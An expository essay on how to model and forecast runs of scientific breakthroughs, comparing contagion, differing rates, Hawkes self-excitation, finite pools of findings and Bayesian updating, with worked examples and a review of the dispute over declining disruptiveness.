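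In 1920 Greenwood and Yule modeled industrial accidents by assuming that each worker had a fixed accident rate, and that the rates varied between workers according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. In 1923 Eggenberger and Pólya instead imagined drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with extra balls of the same color, which made that color more likely on the next draw. With many draws and a small chance of drawing a given color on each, the count of that color approaches the same negative binomial distribution as in the accident model.

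The result carries over to breakthroughs. Suppose that a large number of fields average two breakthroughs per decade, with a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.8. One explanation is that each field has its own constant rate, and that these rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.2 per year. The other is that all fields start with a rate of 0.2 per year, and that after k breakthroughs in t years a field's hazard rate is

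(2.5 + k) / (12.5 + t)

so that each breakthrough raises the rate and each quiet year lowers it. Both explanations produce exactly the same spread of counts per decade.

Exact dates would not distinguish the two explanations either. If each field has a constant but unknown rate, the same formula gives the best estimate of that rate from the field's record so far. The two explanations therefore imply the same forecast at every moment, although breakthroughs cause others in only one of them. Feller concluded in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that a good fit to any of the "contagious" distributions then in use could not establish real contagion. His example was football, where the spread of goals per game could mean that scoring makes a team more likely to score again, or just that some teams are better. He thought the truth was probably a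 mixture of the two.

Researchers can rule out some mechanisms by comparing successive periods. In *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, Rockhold and Kilpatrick (1981) considered three ways that episodes of illness could produce negative binomial counts, and what each would mean for the first and second halves of a study.

| Mechanism | Counts in the two halves | Average in the second half |
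|---|---|---|
| Patients have constant but different rates | Correlated | Same |
| Each episode permanently raises a patient's rate | Correlated | Higher |
| Episodes come in short, independent spells | Uncorrelated | Same |

In simulations with 1,000 patients, tests based on these differences worked well, but they could not distinguish constant rates that differ between patients from contagion of the kind in the formula above. The tests also need many patients, and physics has only one history to study. Using different scientific fields in place of patients would help, but a higher average in the second half could then come from the growth of science.

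Silverberg and Verspagen found that yearly counts of basic innovations were overdispersed but showed no persistence from year to year. This looks most like the short spells, because a spell that ends within a year adds to the variance of yearly counts without affecting the next year's count.

Growth is a problem for Hawkes models too. Notarmuzi and colleagues found that when n = 1 and spontaneous events are frequent, the sizes and durations of bursts match those of a Poisson process with a steadily rising rate. A method that Reinhart calls stochastic declustering estimates the probability that an earlier event triggered a given one, but the estimate depends on the assumed background rate. If the model assumes a constant background rate when the real one rises and falls, the method will wrongly attribute some of the effects of a shared cause to triggering.

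Researchers disagree about what causes bursts in emails and other human activities, even with far more data than they have on breakthroughs. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes several explanations. Some models use self-excitation, in which one event makes another more likely. In another model, people start email sessions at a rate that follows their daily and weekly routines, then send several messages per session. This model combines an outside rhythm with short cascades, and it fits the email data well.

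### How a discovery can open up others

The Hawkes process assumes that events trigger others without explaining how. One explanation is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which consists of everything that is one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings further things within reach. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this idea into a version of Pólya's urn, in which each color represents an idea, a song or an invention:

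1. Draw a ball at random and record its color.
2. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same color, because people tend to return to what they know.
3. If the color has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a completely new color.

The third step represents the expanding adjacent possible. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colors seen after N draws grows roughly as N^(ν/ρ). With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, for example, each novelty adds three new colors, but a hundred times as many draws produce only about ten times as many novelties. Familiar balls fill the urn faster than new ones, so novelties make up a shrinking share of draws even as the number of possible colors grows. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties make up a steady share of draws.

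This version of the urn adds new possibilities but doesn't favor them over the other balls. To produce clusters of related novelties, Tria and colleagues gave balls added at the same time a common label. In each draw, a ball has a weight of 1 if it has the same label as the last ball drawn, if the last ball brought it in, or if it brought in the last ball's group. All other balls have a lower weight, η. If η is 0.1, an unrelated ball is a tenth as likely to come up as a related one. This keeps attention close to the latest find, so related novelties come in bursts.

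Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of Wikipedia edits, online music listening, words in texts and tags on websites. In all four, related items appeared closer together than in randomly shuffled versions of the same records, as the model with labels predicts. This is good evidence that related items cluster, but weaker evidence that one triggers the next. Someone may play several songs by one artist because the first led to the others, or because a friend recommended the whole album. None of the data sets consists of scientific discoveries, and a "novelty" can be a listener hearing an old song for the first time.

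A better test would be hard to run, because researchers can observe what people found but not everything they could have found. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), a later review of urn models, acknowledges that nobody knows what the adjacent possible looks like.

Silverberg and Verspagen's percolation model gives more structure to the space of possibilities. Percolation theory describes how liquid flows through porous material. In the model, each column of a grid represents a type of technology, and height represents performance. Some squares are possible and others are not, and firms discover which by searching near their best technology. A discovered square becomes usable only when an unbroken path of discovered squares connects it to the bottom of the grid.

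Some discoveries can't be used until a missing link is found, and then several may become usable at once. If five discoveries depend on the same missing link, finding it makes six technologies usable on the same date, counting the link itself, perhaps after a long quiet period. Silverberg reports that innovations in the model cluster more when they are more radical. This matches the way patent counts change smoothly over time while counts of basic innovations jump.

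The percolation model also shows a limit of the tests for persistence. In the model, the missing link causes the other finds to become usable immediately, so a test that looks for effects from one year to the next would miss this. Silverberg and Verspagen's failure to find such effects in the historical data is therefore little evidence against one breakthrough triggering others within the same year.

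### Hot streaks

Individual careers provide far more data than the history of a field. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) covers 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. The researchers measured success by auction prices, IMDB ratings, and citations within ten years of publication. They shuffled the order of the works in each career to see what chance would produce.

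Each person's best, second-best and third-best works could come at any point in the sequence, but they tended to come close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as in the shuffled careers. The ratio was 1.48 for artists and 1.42 for directors. These effects are modest. In a career of 50 papers, the top two would be consecutive 4% of the time by chance, and a 1.57-fold increase raises this to about 6%.

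Liu and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which the typical quality of a person's work jumps to a higher level, stays there for a while and then drops back. When they fitted it to real careers, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. The most common length was 3.7 years. Scientists did not publish more papers than usual during a streak, but the papers were more successful.

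If each success made the next one more likely, with an effect that faded over time, we might expect a sudden jump followed by a gradual decline. Liu and colleagues tested that pattern and several others, including a gradual rise and fall. Only a flat, temporary increase matched the data. The most successful work was also about as likely to come before the second most successful as after it, so the smaller hits do not seem to be mainly follow-ups to the biggest one. Both results seem to fit a temporary shared cause better than a chain of successes. They don't rule out triggering, since a small success could lead to a bigger one. Liu and colleagues left the cause open.

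Fame is another possible explanation, because a successful paper draws attention to its author's other work. But fame usually lasts, so it would not easily explain why an author's new papers become less successful again after a few years.

A follow-up study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021), looked at what people worked on before and during their streaks. It used image recognition to sort paintings by style, plots and casts to sort films, and shared references to sort papers by topic. It then measured variety on a scale from 0 to 1. Four papers on one topic score 0, two papers on each of two topics score 0.5, and four papers on four different topics score 1.

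People tended to work on unusually varied topics before a streak and to concentrate on fewer once it began. Compared with randomized careers, this shift from exploration to focus raised the chance of a streak starting by 19.2% for scientists, 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. Streaks were less likely than usual to start when people explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first. Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a streak and larger ones during it.

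An increase of 19.2% would turn a 10% chance into about 12%, so this sequence is not much use for predicting when a streak will start, but it does suggest where streaks come from. The chemist John Fenn explored several topics before concentrating on electrospray ionization, a way of preparing large molecules for weighing, which won him a share of the 2002 Nobel prize. Later successes that relied on the method count as self-excitation if the method is on the list of breakthroughs, and as having a shared cause if the list leaves out methods.

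Hot streaks do not explain why whole fields have bursts. Streaks start at random points in people's careers, so in a large field they should mostly average out. For a field to have a burst, many people's streaks have to coincide, which requires either a shared cause or people building on each other's work.

### Evidence beyond the dates

The most direct evidence of self-excitation is that later work uses an earlier discovery. Historians know a lot about who used what in the run of physics discoveries from 1925 to 1928. The run has eight discoveries, counting the two demonstrations of electron diffraction as one, and at least three of them used earlier ones in the run. Born interpreted Schrödinger's waves, Heisenberg derived the uncertainty principle from the new quantum mechanics, and Dirac combined that mechanics with relativity. However, Schrödinger developed wave mechanics from Louis de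 Broglie's idea that particles behave like waves, not from Heisenberg's matrix mechanics. Schrödinger and Heisenberg were both responding to the failures of the old quantum theory, a shared cause.

The branching ratio n is the fraction of events that are triggered, so three out of eight gives an estimate of about 0.4. But the estimate depends on where the list begins. Adding de Broglie's 1923 proposal of matter waves would make wave mechanics and electron diffraction count as triggered too, raising the fraction to five out of nine.

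Counting use in this way also tends to overstate causation. Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Schrödinger's wave mechanics turned out to be mathematically equivalent, so physicists could have built on either one. Without matrix mechanics, some later discoveries might have been delayed only slightly. Counting citations overstates causation even more, because researchers often cite papers they did not need.

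If fields that rarely use each other's results speed up at the same time, after allowing for their long-term trends, a shared cause, such as funding or a new instrument, is a more likely explanation than triggering. Jones and Weinberg found a shift towards younger prizewinners in early twentieth-century physics, but not in chemistry or medicine. This is evidence against a cause that affected all three sciences equally, such as the growth of universities. It can't distinguish triggering within physics from a cause specific to physics.

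An outside shock makes a better test, because its timing doesn't depend on how close the discoveries were. Suppose a temporary grant program directly produces ten extra discoveries over five years. Without self-excitation, the rate returns to normal when the money stops. With n = 0.5, the ten discoveries will eventually lead to ten more on average, some of them after the program has ended. Researchers would need to compare the field with a similar one that received no money, and to check that the grants left no equipment or trained people behind, since these could keep the rate high without any triggering.

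Mendel's work provides something close to a natural experiment, because it reached scientists twice. It had little effect after 1865, but its rediscovery in 1900 started a busy period in the study of heredity. The simplest explanation is that a discovery can't trigger others if hardly anyone notices it. But biologists had also learned much more about cells and chromosomes by 1900, so the field may have been readier to use Mendel's laws. The discoveries that followed 1900 probably needed both Mendel's laws and a shared cause, the improved knowledge of cells and chromosomes.

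## Do breakthroughs use up what is left to find?

A discovery can lead to others, but it also leaves one fewer to make. Nobody can discover oxygen again, for example. If this depletion is strong, a run of breakthroughs is a reason to expect fewer afterwards.

### A finite pool

As in the example of a new instrument, suppose a field has N findings within reach, each with a hazard rate of h per year. After k discoveries, the hazard rate for the whole field is

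h(N − k)

so every discovery lowers it by h. With N = 20 and h = 0.01, the field starts at 0.2 breakthroughs per year. A run of five leaves 15 findings and a rate of 0.15, which lengthens the average wait for the next one from 5 years to 6.7. If the pool instead has 200 findings with a hazard rate of 0.001 each, the field starts at the same rate, but a run of five lowers it by only 2.5%. Depletion therefore matters to a forecaster only if the run is large compared with the pool.

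On its own, a finite pool produces the opposite of clustering. Counts vary less than in a Poisson process, and busy periods tend to be followed by quieter ones. In the pool of 20, a decade with five discoveries is followed by an average of 1.4 in the next decade, while an empty decade is followed by 1.9. A difference this small would be almost impossible to detect in one field's history.

The rate of discovery also depends on the number of researchers, R. If h is proportional to R, so that h = aR, the field makes aR(N − k) discoveries per year, or a(N − k) per researcher. Depletion can then go unnoticed for a long time if the workforce is growing, because the number of breakthroughs per year can stay level while the number per researcher falls.

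### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have found this pattern in several industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that research effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year.

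But the doublings did not become rarer. As the blog Nintil points out, Bloom and colleagues measured the growing research effort needed to sustain steady progress, not a slowdown. It also mentions a follow-up study that extended the finding beyond the United States.

A falling yield doesn't show that a field is about to run out of findings, either. If chip density worked like the pool above, with each doubling as one finding, an 18-fold fall in yield would mean that only one-eighteenth of the doublings available in 1971 remained in 2014. Chipmakers had made about 21 by then, so roughly one would have been left. They have doubled density at least twice since. More plausibly, findings differ in difficulty and researchers make the easy ones first, so the yield falls much faster than the pool shrinks. Researchers may also need longer training to reach the frontier, or duplicate each other's work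 more often as their numbers grow. Either would lower the yield without any depletion.

The size of the fall also depends on how productivity is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined, so if progress were measured by the number of transistors added per chip, productivity would have risen about 160,000-fold over the same period. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

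### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Bloom and colleagues studied technologies and firms. For science as a whole, the most discussed evidence comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They analyzed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, using a version of the disruption index called the CD index. For a given paper, it is

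CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1 to 1, and Park and colleagues counted citations from the first five years.

A hypothetical paper has two references. Over the next five years, four papers cite it but neither of its references, one cites both it and one of its references, and three cite only its references. The table shows the paper's score, and how the score changes if a database loses the two references or if two of the first four papers had longer reference lists that included one of them.

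| Case | F | B | R | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Database has lost the paper's references | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later papers have longer reference lists | 2 | 3 | 3 | −0.125 |

The paper's contribution to science is the same in all three cases.

Park and colleagues found that the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also became less common in paper titles, while verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common.

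These results seem to support depletion, but Park and colleagues doubted that explanation because the declines were similar across fields, and it would be odd for every field to run out of easy discoveries at about the same time. They attributed part of the decline to researchers using a narrower range of earlier work. However, a change in databases or citation habits that affected all fields could also produce similar declines.

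More importantly for forecasting, Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed almost constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers grew. They suggested there might be a fixed "carrying capacity" for highly disruptive work, but also noted that the fields producing it kept changing.

### The dispute over missing references

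A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as in the second row of the table. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in the original data had a score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the charts of the score distribution, but the yearly averages included them. Without them, the decline in average scores almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

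Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Such entries can easily create a downward trend in the average score. If they make up 30% of papers in an early year and 1% in a late one, and all other papers average 0.05 throughout, the overall average falls from about 0.34 to 0.06.

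Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were worse than their own. Web of Science, the database behind the original study of papers, is not openly available, so Holst and colleagues had sampled papers from a free alternative, SciSciNet. About 20% of the SciSciNet entries that could be matched to another database were not research. They included millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, and some Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. The sample is therefore poor evidence of errors in Web of Science, though the 972,161 perfect scores did come from that database.

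The reply also applied the critics' own regression model, which allows for papers with no recorded references, to the original data. The score still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. Both falls were highly statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a trivial change would be, so the size of the fall matters more. The adjusted fall is between a sixth and a quarter of the raw falls given above for papers, and about half of the raw fall for patents. The model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing references may not account for all of the difference between the raw and adjusted falls.

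Park and colleagues call the remaining fall for papers large because it is roughly as big as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a few extreme scores pull up the average for Nobel-winning papers.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title to say that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline is real and large. Curry and Waltman (2026) took neither side in *Disruption eruption*, writing that the exchange had not settled the matter, partly because outsiders can't freely check the Web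 of Science data. Holst told *The Economist* that his team had reconstructed the original analysis, but Russell Funk replied that they had done it improperly.

Changes in citing are a separate problem. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that scores tend to fall as the literature grows and there is more to cite, as in the last row of the table. In its reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, but the data start in 1995, after most of the reported decline. The paper's 2024 preprint describes work by Macher and colleagues, who restored missing patent citations and found disruption rising in several patent fields.

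Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, collected 105 studies and report that a large majority found a decline in disruptiveness. The most useful of these studies don't use citations. One used the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in cars and mobile phones by comparing the features of successive models. But many of the 105 studies use the same few databases and could share the same errors, so they are not independent tests. Park, Leahey and Funk are also co-authors of the 2026 paper, and most of the studies were found through citations to four papers, including their own.

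The evidence therefore supports some decline in average disruptiveness, though for papers the decline is probably much smaller than the original figures showed. The evidence about breakthroughs is weaker. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* shows that a paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers are counted. It also reports that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, which is implausible as a ranking of scientific breakthroughs. Even the steady number of highly disruptive papers is uncertain, since some may score high only because their references are missing.

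### Discoveries that refill the pool

The idea of a finite pool also leaves out the findings that a discovery makes possible. Physicists found the basic equations of quantum mechanics in 1925–1928 and soon applied them to chemical bonds, crystals and radioactive decay. Dirac later recalled the period as a time when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. He was describing a high yield per researcher just after a run of breakthroughs, when depletion alone would predict a low yield.

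*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) similarly distinguishes papers that extend existing lines of work from those that open new gaps in knowledge. Wu and colleagues list some fields where disruptiveness has risen, including fetal surgery and AI research after 2014. These fields are young or changing fast, so one would expect new pools to open in them. But AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020.

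To add new findings to the model, suppose each discovery removes one finding from the pool and brings m others within reach. The pool shrinks if m is below 1, stays the same size if m is 1, and grows if m is above 1. If researchers eventually discover every finding in the pool, m is also the branching ratio, because each discovery leads directly to m more.

The rate of basic innovations has risen over the long term, which is some evidence that the number of breakthroughs per year has not been falling. The number of scientists grew much faster, so the yield per scientist must have fallen, but enough new possibilities and new researchers arrived to keep the total rising. This could change if the number of researchers stopped growing. If the yield per researcher fell by 7% a year, as it has for Moore's law, a constant number of researchers would make half as many advances per year after about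 ten years.

### The hazard rate after a run

The table shows what happens after a run of five breakthroughs in the earlier pool of 20 findings, which has a starting rate of 0.2 per year. New findings have the same hazard rate as old ones.

| Assumption | Rate just after the run | Rate in the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing refills the pool | 0.15 | Falls towards zero |
| Nothing refills the pool, but the number of researchers doubles during the run | 0.30 | Falls towards zero, faster |
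| Each discovery opens one new finding after a delay | 0.15 | Returns to about 0.20 |
| Each discovery opens two new findings at once | 0.25 | Keeps rising until something else limits it |

The rate of breakthroughs just after a run can therefore be a poor guide to the long term. When many new researchers join a field, its discoveries may seem to be leading to more discoveries when the field is really using up a fixed supply twice as fast. Breakthroughs may also become rare after a run only because researchers haven't yet learned how to use the new results.

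Forecasters usually don't know how many findings are within reach, and a run of discoveries is evidence that there are many. Suppose a field has either 10 or 40 findings within reach, with equal probability, and each has a hazard rate of 0.02 per year. The average is 25 findings, so the starting forecast is 0.5 discoveries per year. If researchers then make five discoveries in the first decade, the probability that the field started with 40 rises from 50% to 87%. The expected number of findings left is about 31, so the forecast rises to 0.62 per year. But if the field did start with 40, only 35 remain and the true rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7 per year, so a forecaster who had known the starting number would have lowered the forecast.

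## How far should a recent run raise the estimate for the next breakthrough?

A run of discoveries can raise a forecast even if breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant rate, because forecasters don't know the rate and a busy decade suggests that it is higher than they thought. How far they should raise their estimate depends on how much they knew about the rate before the run.

### Learning an unknown rate

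A convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate λ is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b, and a larger b for the same mean represents more confidence. If breakthroughs arrive by a Poisson process, the probability of seeing k of them in T years is proportional to

λᵏ e^(−λT)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the two:

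λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a, and b + T in place of b. The new estimate of the rate is its mean,

(a + k) / (b + T)

The starting distribution, called the prior, therefore works like an imaginary record of *a* breakthroughs in *b* years, which the forecaster adds to the real one. The formula (2.5 + *k*)/(12.5 + *t*), from the earlier comparison of contagion with differing rates, is this calculation with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 12.5.

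Suppose two forecasters each start with an estimate of 0.1 breakthroughs per year, and then see five in ten years. The first has almost no history and uses a = 1 and b = 10, so the estimate triples to 6/20, or 0.3. The second started with the same prior but also has a record of 20 breakthroughs in the previous 200 years, which makes a = 21 and b = 210, so the estimate rises only to 26/220, or 0.118. Provided the rate is constant, the same run should raise the estimate much more in a field with a short record than in one with a long record.

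The choice of b matters a lot, and data from other fields can help with it. If every field has its own constant rate and these rates follow a gamma distribution, the variance-to-mean ratio of their counts over T years is

1 + T/b

A ratio of 2 for counts per decade implies b = 10, while a ratio of 1.1 implies b = 100. Suppose the average is one breakthrough per decade. Fields that had five in one decade will average 3.0 in the next if b = 10, but 1.4 if b = 100. Both figures are above the overall average of one but below the five in the recent run.

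The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next t years is

1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a+k)

For the forecaster with the short record, this gives a 25% chance of at least one breakthrough in the next year. Treating 0.3 as the known rate would give 26%, so uncertainty about the rate hardly matters over one year. It matters more over ten years, raising the chance of no breakthroughs from 5% to 9%.

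### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

The best-known formula of this kind is older. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial, after S successes in N trials, at

(S + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Zabell (1989) traces the debate over it up to Bruno de Finetti, who replaced the unknown chance with the assumption that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. That assumption is in doubt after a run. If order doesn't matter, five breakthroughs in the last decade should affect the forecast no more than five in a decade two centuries ago.

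The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Under the rule, the chance of another decade without earthquakes is 67% if the whole decade is one trial and 52% if each year is a trial. Similarly, after five breakthroughs in ten years, each in a different year, the rule gives a 50% chance of another next year with yearly trials and 44% with monthly ones.

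As the trials get shorter, the estimate approaches 44%, the value the gamma formula gives with a = 1 and b = 0. Sevilla and Erdil recommend these settings when the forecaster fixed the observation period in advance and has no other information. They warn that the settings give too high an estimate when there is reason to expect a long wait.

The 44% is much higher than the 25% above because the 25% calculation, with b = 10, adds ten imaginary years to the record. Both calculations add one imaginary breakthrough. The extra years have a large effect because the real record is only ten years long. With all 210 years, raising b from 0 to 10 lowers the answer by less than one percentage point.

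Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out how optimistic Laplace's rule is about hard projects. With yearly trials, it gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson's alternative, developed to forecast when AI will match human abilities, needs four inputs:

- the date when serious attempts began
- what counts as a trial
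- the probability of success on the first trial
- a number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly new evidence outweighs the starting estimate

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the estimate after k successes in n trials is

(v + k) / (vN + n)

With yearly trials, N = 10 and v = 1, five successes in ten years give 6/20 again. A semi-informative prior is therefore almost the same as a gamma prior with a = v and b = vN, but its inputs are easier to judge. Davidson suggests choosing the first-trial probability from similar projects. In an invented example, 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years of effort. With one virtual success, the chance of success within n trials is n/(N − 1 + n), so a 25% chance within 20 trials requires N = 61.

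Davidson also tries defining a trial by the amount of research done instead of by the year, which makes sense for any growing field. Suppose a field had 20 breakthroughs in 200 years and five in the next ten, and its workforce quadrupled at the start of those ten years. If one unit is the work the field did in a year before it grew, the record is 25 breakthroughs in 240 units, or 0.104 per unit. At four units a year, the expected number of breakthroughs in the last decade is 4.2, so the run of five needs no further explanation. The chance of another next year is 34% under this model, because the workforce is still larger.

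### One run under four models

Suppose the workforce stayed the same size, so growth can't explain the run. The five recent breakthroughs came 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 years ago. Four models account for them differently.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, the recent run was luck. With 25 breakthroughs in 210 years, the rate is about 0.12 per year, and the chance of at least one breakthrough next year is about 11%. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimate with this much data.

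Under **regime change**, the rate moved to a new level ten years ago, so the forecaster uses only data from the last decade. With a = 1 and b = 10, the estimated rate is 0.3 per year, and the chance of a breakthrough next year is 25%.

**Self-excitation.** Each breakthrough raises the rate of later ones, as in the Hawkes process described earlier. The background rate is 0.06 per year, the branching ratio n is 0.5, and the effect of each breakthrough fades at a rate β of 0.2 per year. A new breakthrough therefore adds nβ, or 0.1 per year, to the hazard rate at first. The hazard rate now is

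0.06 + 0.1 × (e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.6) + e^(−1.0) + e^(−1.4) + e^(−1.8)) = 0.275

This calculation leaves out breakthroughs more than ten years old, which would add less than 0.01. To get the chance of a breakthrough next year, we integrate the hazard rate over the year, assuming no breakthrough happens in the meantime (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*). The integral is 0.255, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.255), or about 22%.

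For later decades, the forecaster also has to allow for new breakthroughs that trigger others. The long-run rate is 0.06/(1 − 0.5), or 0.12 per year, so the current rate is 0.155 above it. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, needed a similar calculation to predict how many views a Facebook post would get. In their formula, excitement fades on average at a rate of β(1 − n) per year. That is 0.1 here, half as fast as the effect of a single breakthrough, because triggered breakthroughs keep the process going. Their model has no constant background, but the same result applies to the excess over the long-run rate. The expected rate t years from now is therefore

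0.12 + 0.155 e^(−0.1t)

**Finite pool.** Suppose eight findings came within reach ten years ago, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. Researchers have made five of them, so three remain, with a combined rate of 0.3 per year. The chance of at least one more next year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. This model fits the run reasonably well, since the expected number of discoveries in the first ten years is 5.1.

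| Model | Rate now, per year | Chance of at least one next year | Expected number in the next 10 years | Expected number 10 to 20 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.12 | 11% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Regime change | 0.30 | 25% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Self-excitation | 0.27 | 22% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Finite pool | 0.30 | 26% | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The three models with a raised rate explain the run in completely different ways, but their estimates for next year are nearly the same, at roughly double the constant-rate estimate. For the decade that begins ten years from now, the regime-change model predicts more than four times as many breakthroughs as the pool model, which predicts fewer than would be expected if the run had been luck.

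The agreement about next year depends on how much of the pool is left. A pool of six findings, each with a hazard rate of about 0.18 per year, could also explain the run. Only one finding would then remain, and the chance of a breakthrough next year would be 16%.

The models disagree about later decades partly because they make simple assumptions. The regime-change model assumes that the new rate lasts. If the rate had a 5% chance per year of falling back to 0.1 permanently, the forecast for next year would hardly change, but the expected number of breakthroughs 10 to 20 years from now would drop from 3.0 to about 2.0. The pool model assumes that breakthroughs no longer come from any other source. Suppose the old rate of 0.1 per year continues alongside a pool of six findings with a hazard rate of 0.1 each, and researchers have already made four of them. The chance of a breakthrough next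 year is still 26%, but the expected number 10 to 20 years from now is 1.5 instead of 0.7.

### How to weight the models

A forecaster who doesn't know which model is right can average their forecasts. Each model's weight is proportional to

(initial weight) × (probability of the actual record under that model)

and the weights have to add up to 1. Davidson combines several semi-informative priors in this way.

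If the rate is constant but unknown, the probability of a particular set of dates has a simple form. Scargle (1999), in *Bayesian Blocks*, uses it to find changes in the brightness of astronomical objects from the arrival times of single photons. For k events in T years, it is

bᵃ Γ(a + k) / (Γ(a) (b + T)^(a+k))

where Γ(m) is (m − 1)! for whole numbers. Strictly speaking, this is a probability density, because the exact dates are continuous, but only ratios matter here. For a regime change, one applies the formula separately to the periods before and after the change, then multiplies the results.

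With a = 1 and b = 10 in each period, the invented field's record is 4.0 times as probable under a rate change ten years ago as under a constant rate. If the two models start with equal weight, the regime-change model ends up with 80% of the weight, and the combined forecast is a 23% chance of a breakthrough next year.

But this assumes someone named the date of the change before seeing the run. If the rate could have changed at any of the 20 boundaries between decades, the forecaster has to average over all of them, and most fit the record badly. If the earlier breakthroughs came one per decade, the average ratio is only 0.84, so the record slightly favors a constant rate. The combined forecast for next year falls to 14%, partly because the change may have been smaller and come long before the run.

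Evidence from outside a run of breakthroughs can be more useful than the run itself. If a major new instrument appeared ten years ago, the forecaster has a date for a possible rise in the rate of breakthroughs that doesn't depend on when the breakthroughs came. This helps only if the forecaster would have picked out that instrument without knowing about the run.

Choosing a model's parameters after seeing the run causes a similar problem. The pool of eight findings makes the dates in the last decade 59 times as probable as the constant-rate model does. But a plain Poisson process with a rate of 0.5 per year, also chosen to match the run, makes them 45 times as probable, so most of the pool's apparent advantage comes from fitting the parameters to the run. A fair comparison would average the probability of the dates over all the pool sizes and hazard rates that seemed plausible beforehand.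 The same applies to self-excitation. Laub and colleagues calculate the probability of a set of dates under self-excitation by multiplying together the hazard rates at those dates, then multiplying by e^(−Λ), where Λ is the hazard rate added up over the whole period.

Forecasters need many events before they can tell from the dates alone whether the rate changed. In *Multiple change-point detection in spatio-temporal seismicity data*, Fiedler, Zöller and colleagues (2018) tested a method for detecting such changes on simulated earthquakes. With 100 events, it could usually detect a change if one rate was more than twice the other, but with 20 events the rate had to rise about tenfold.

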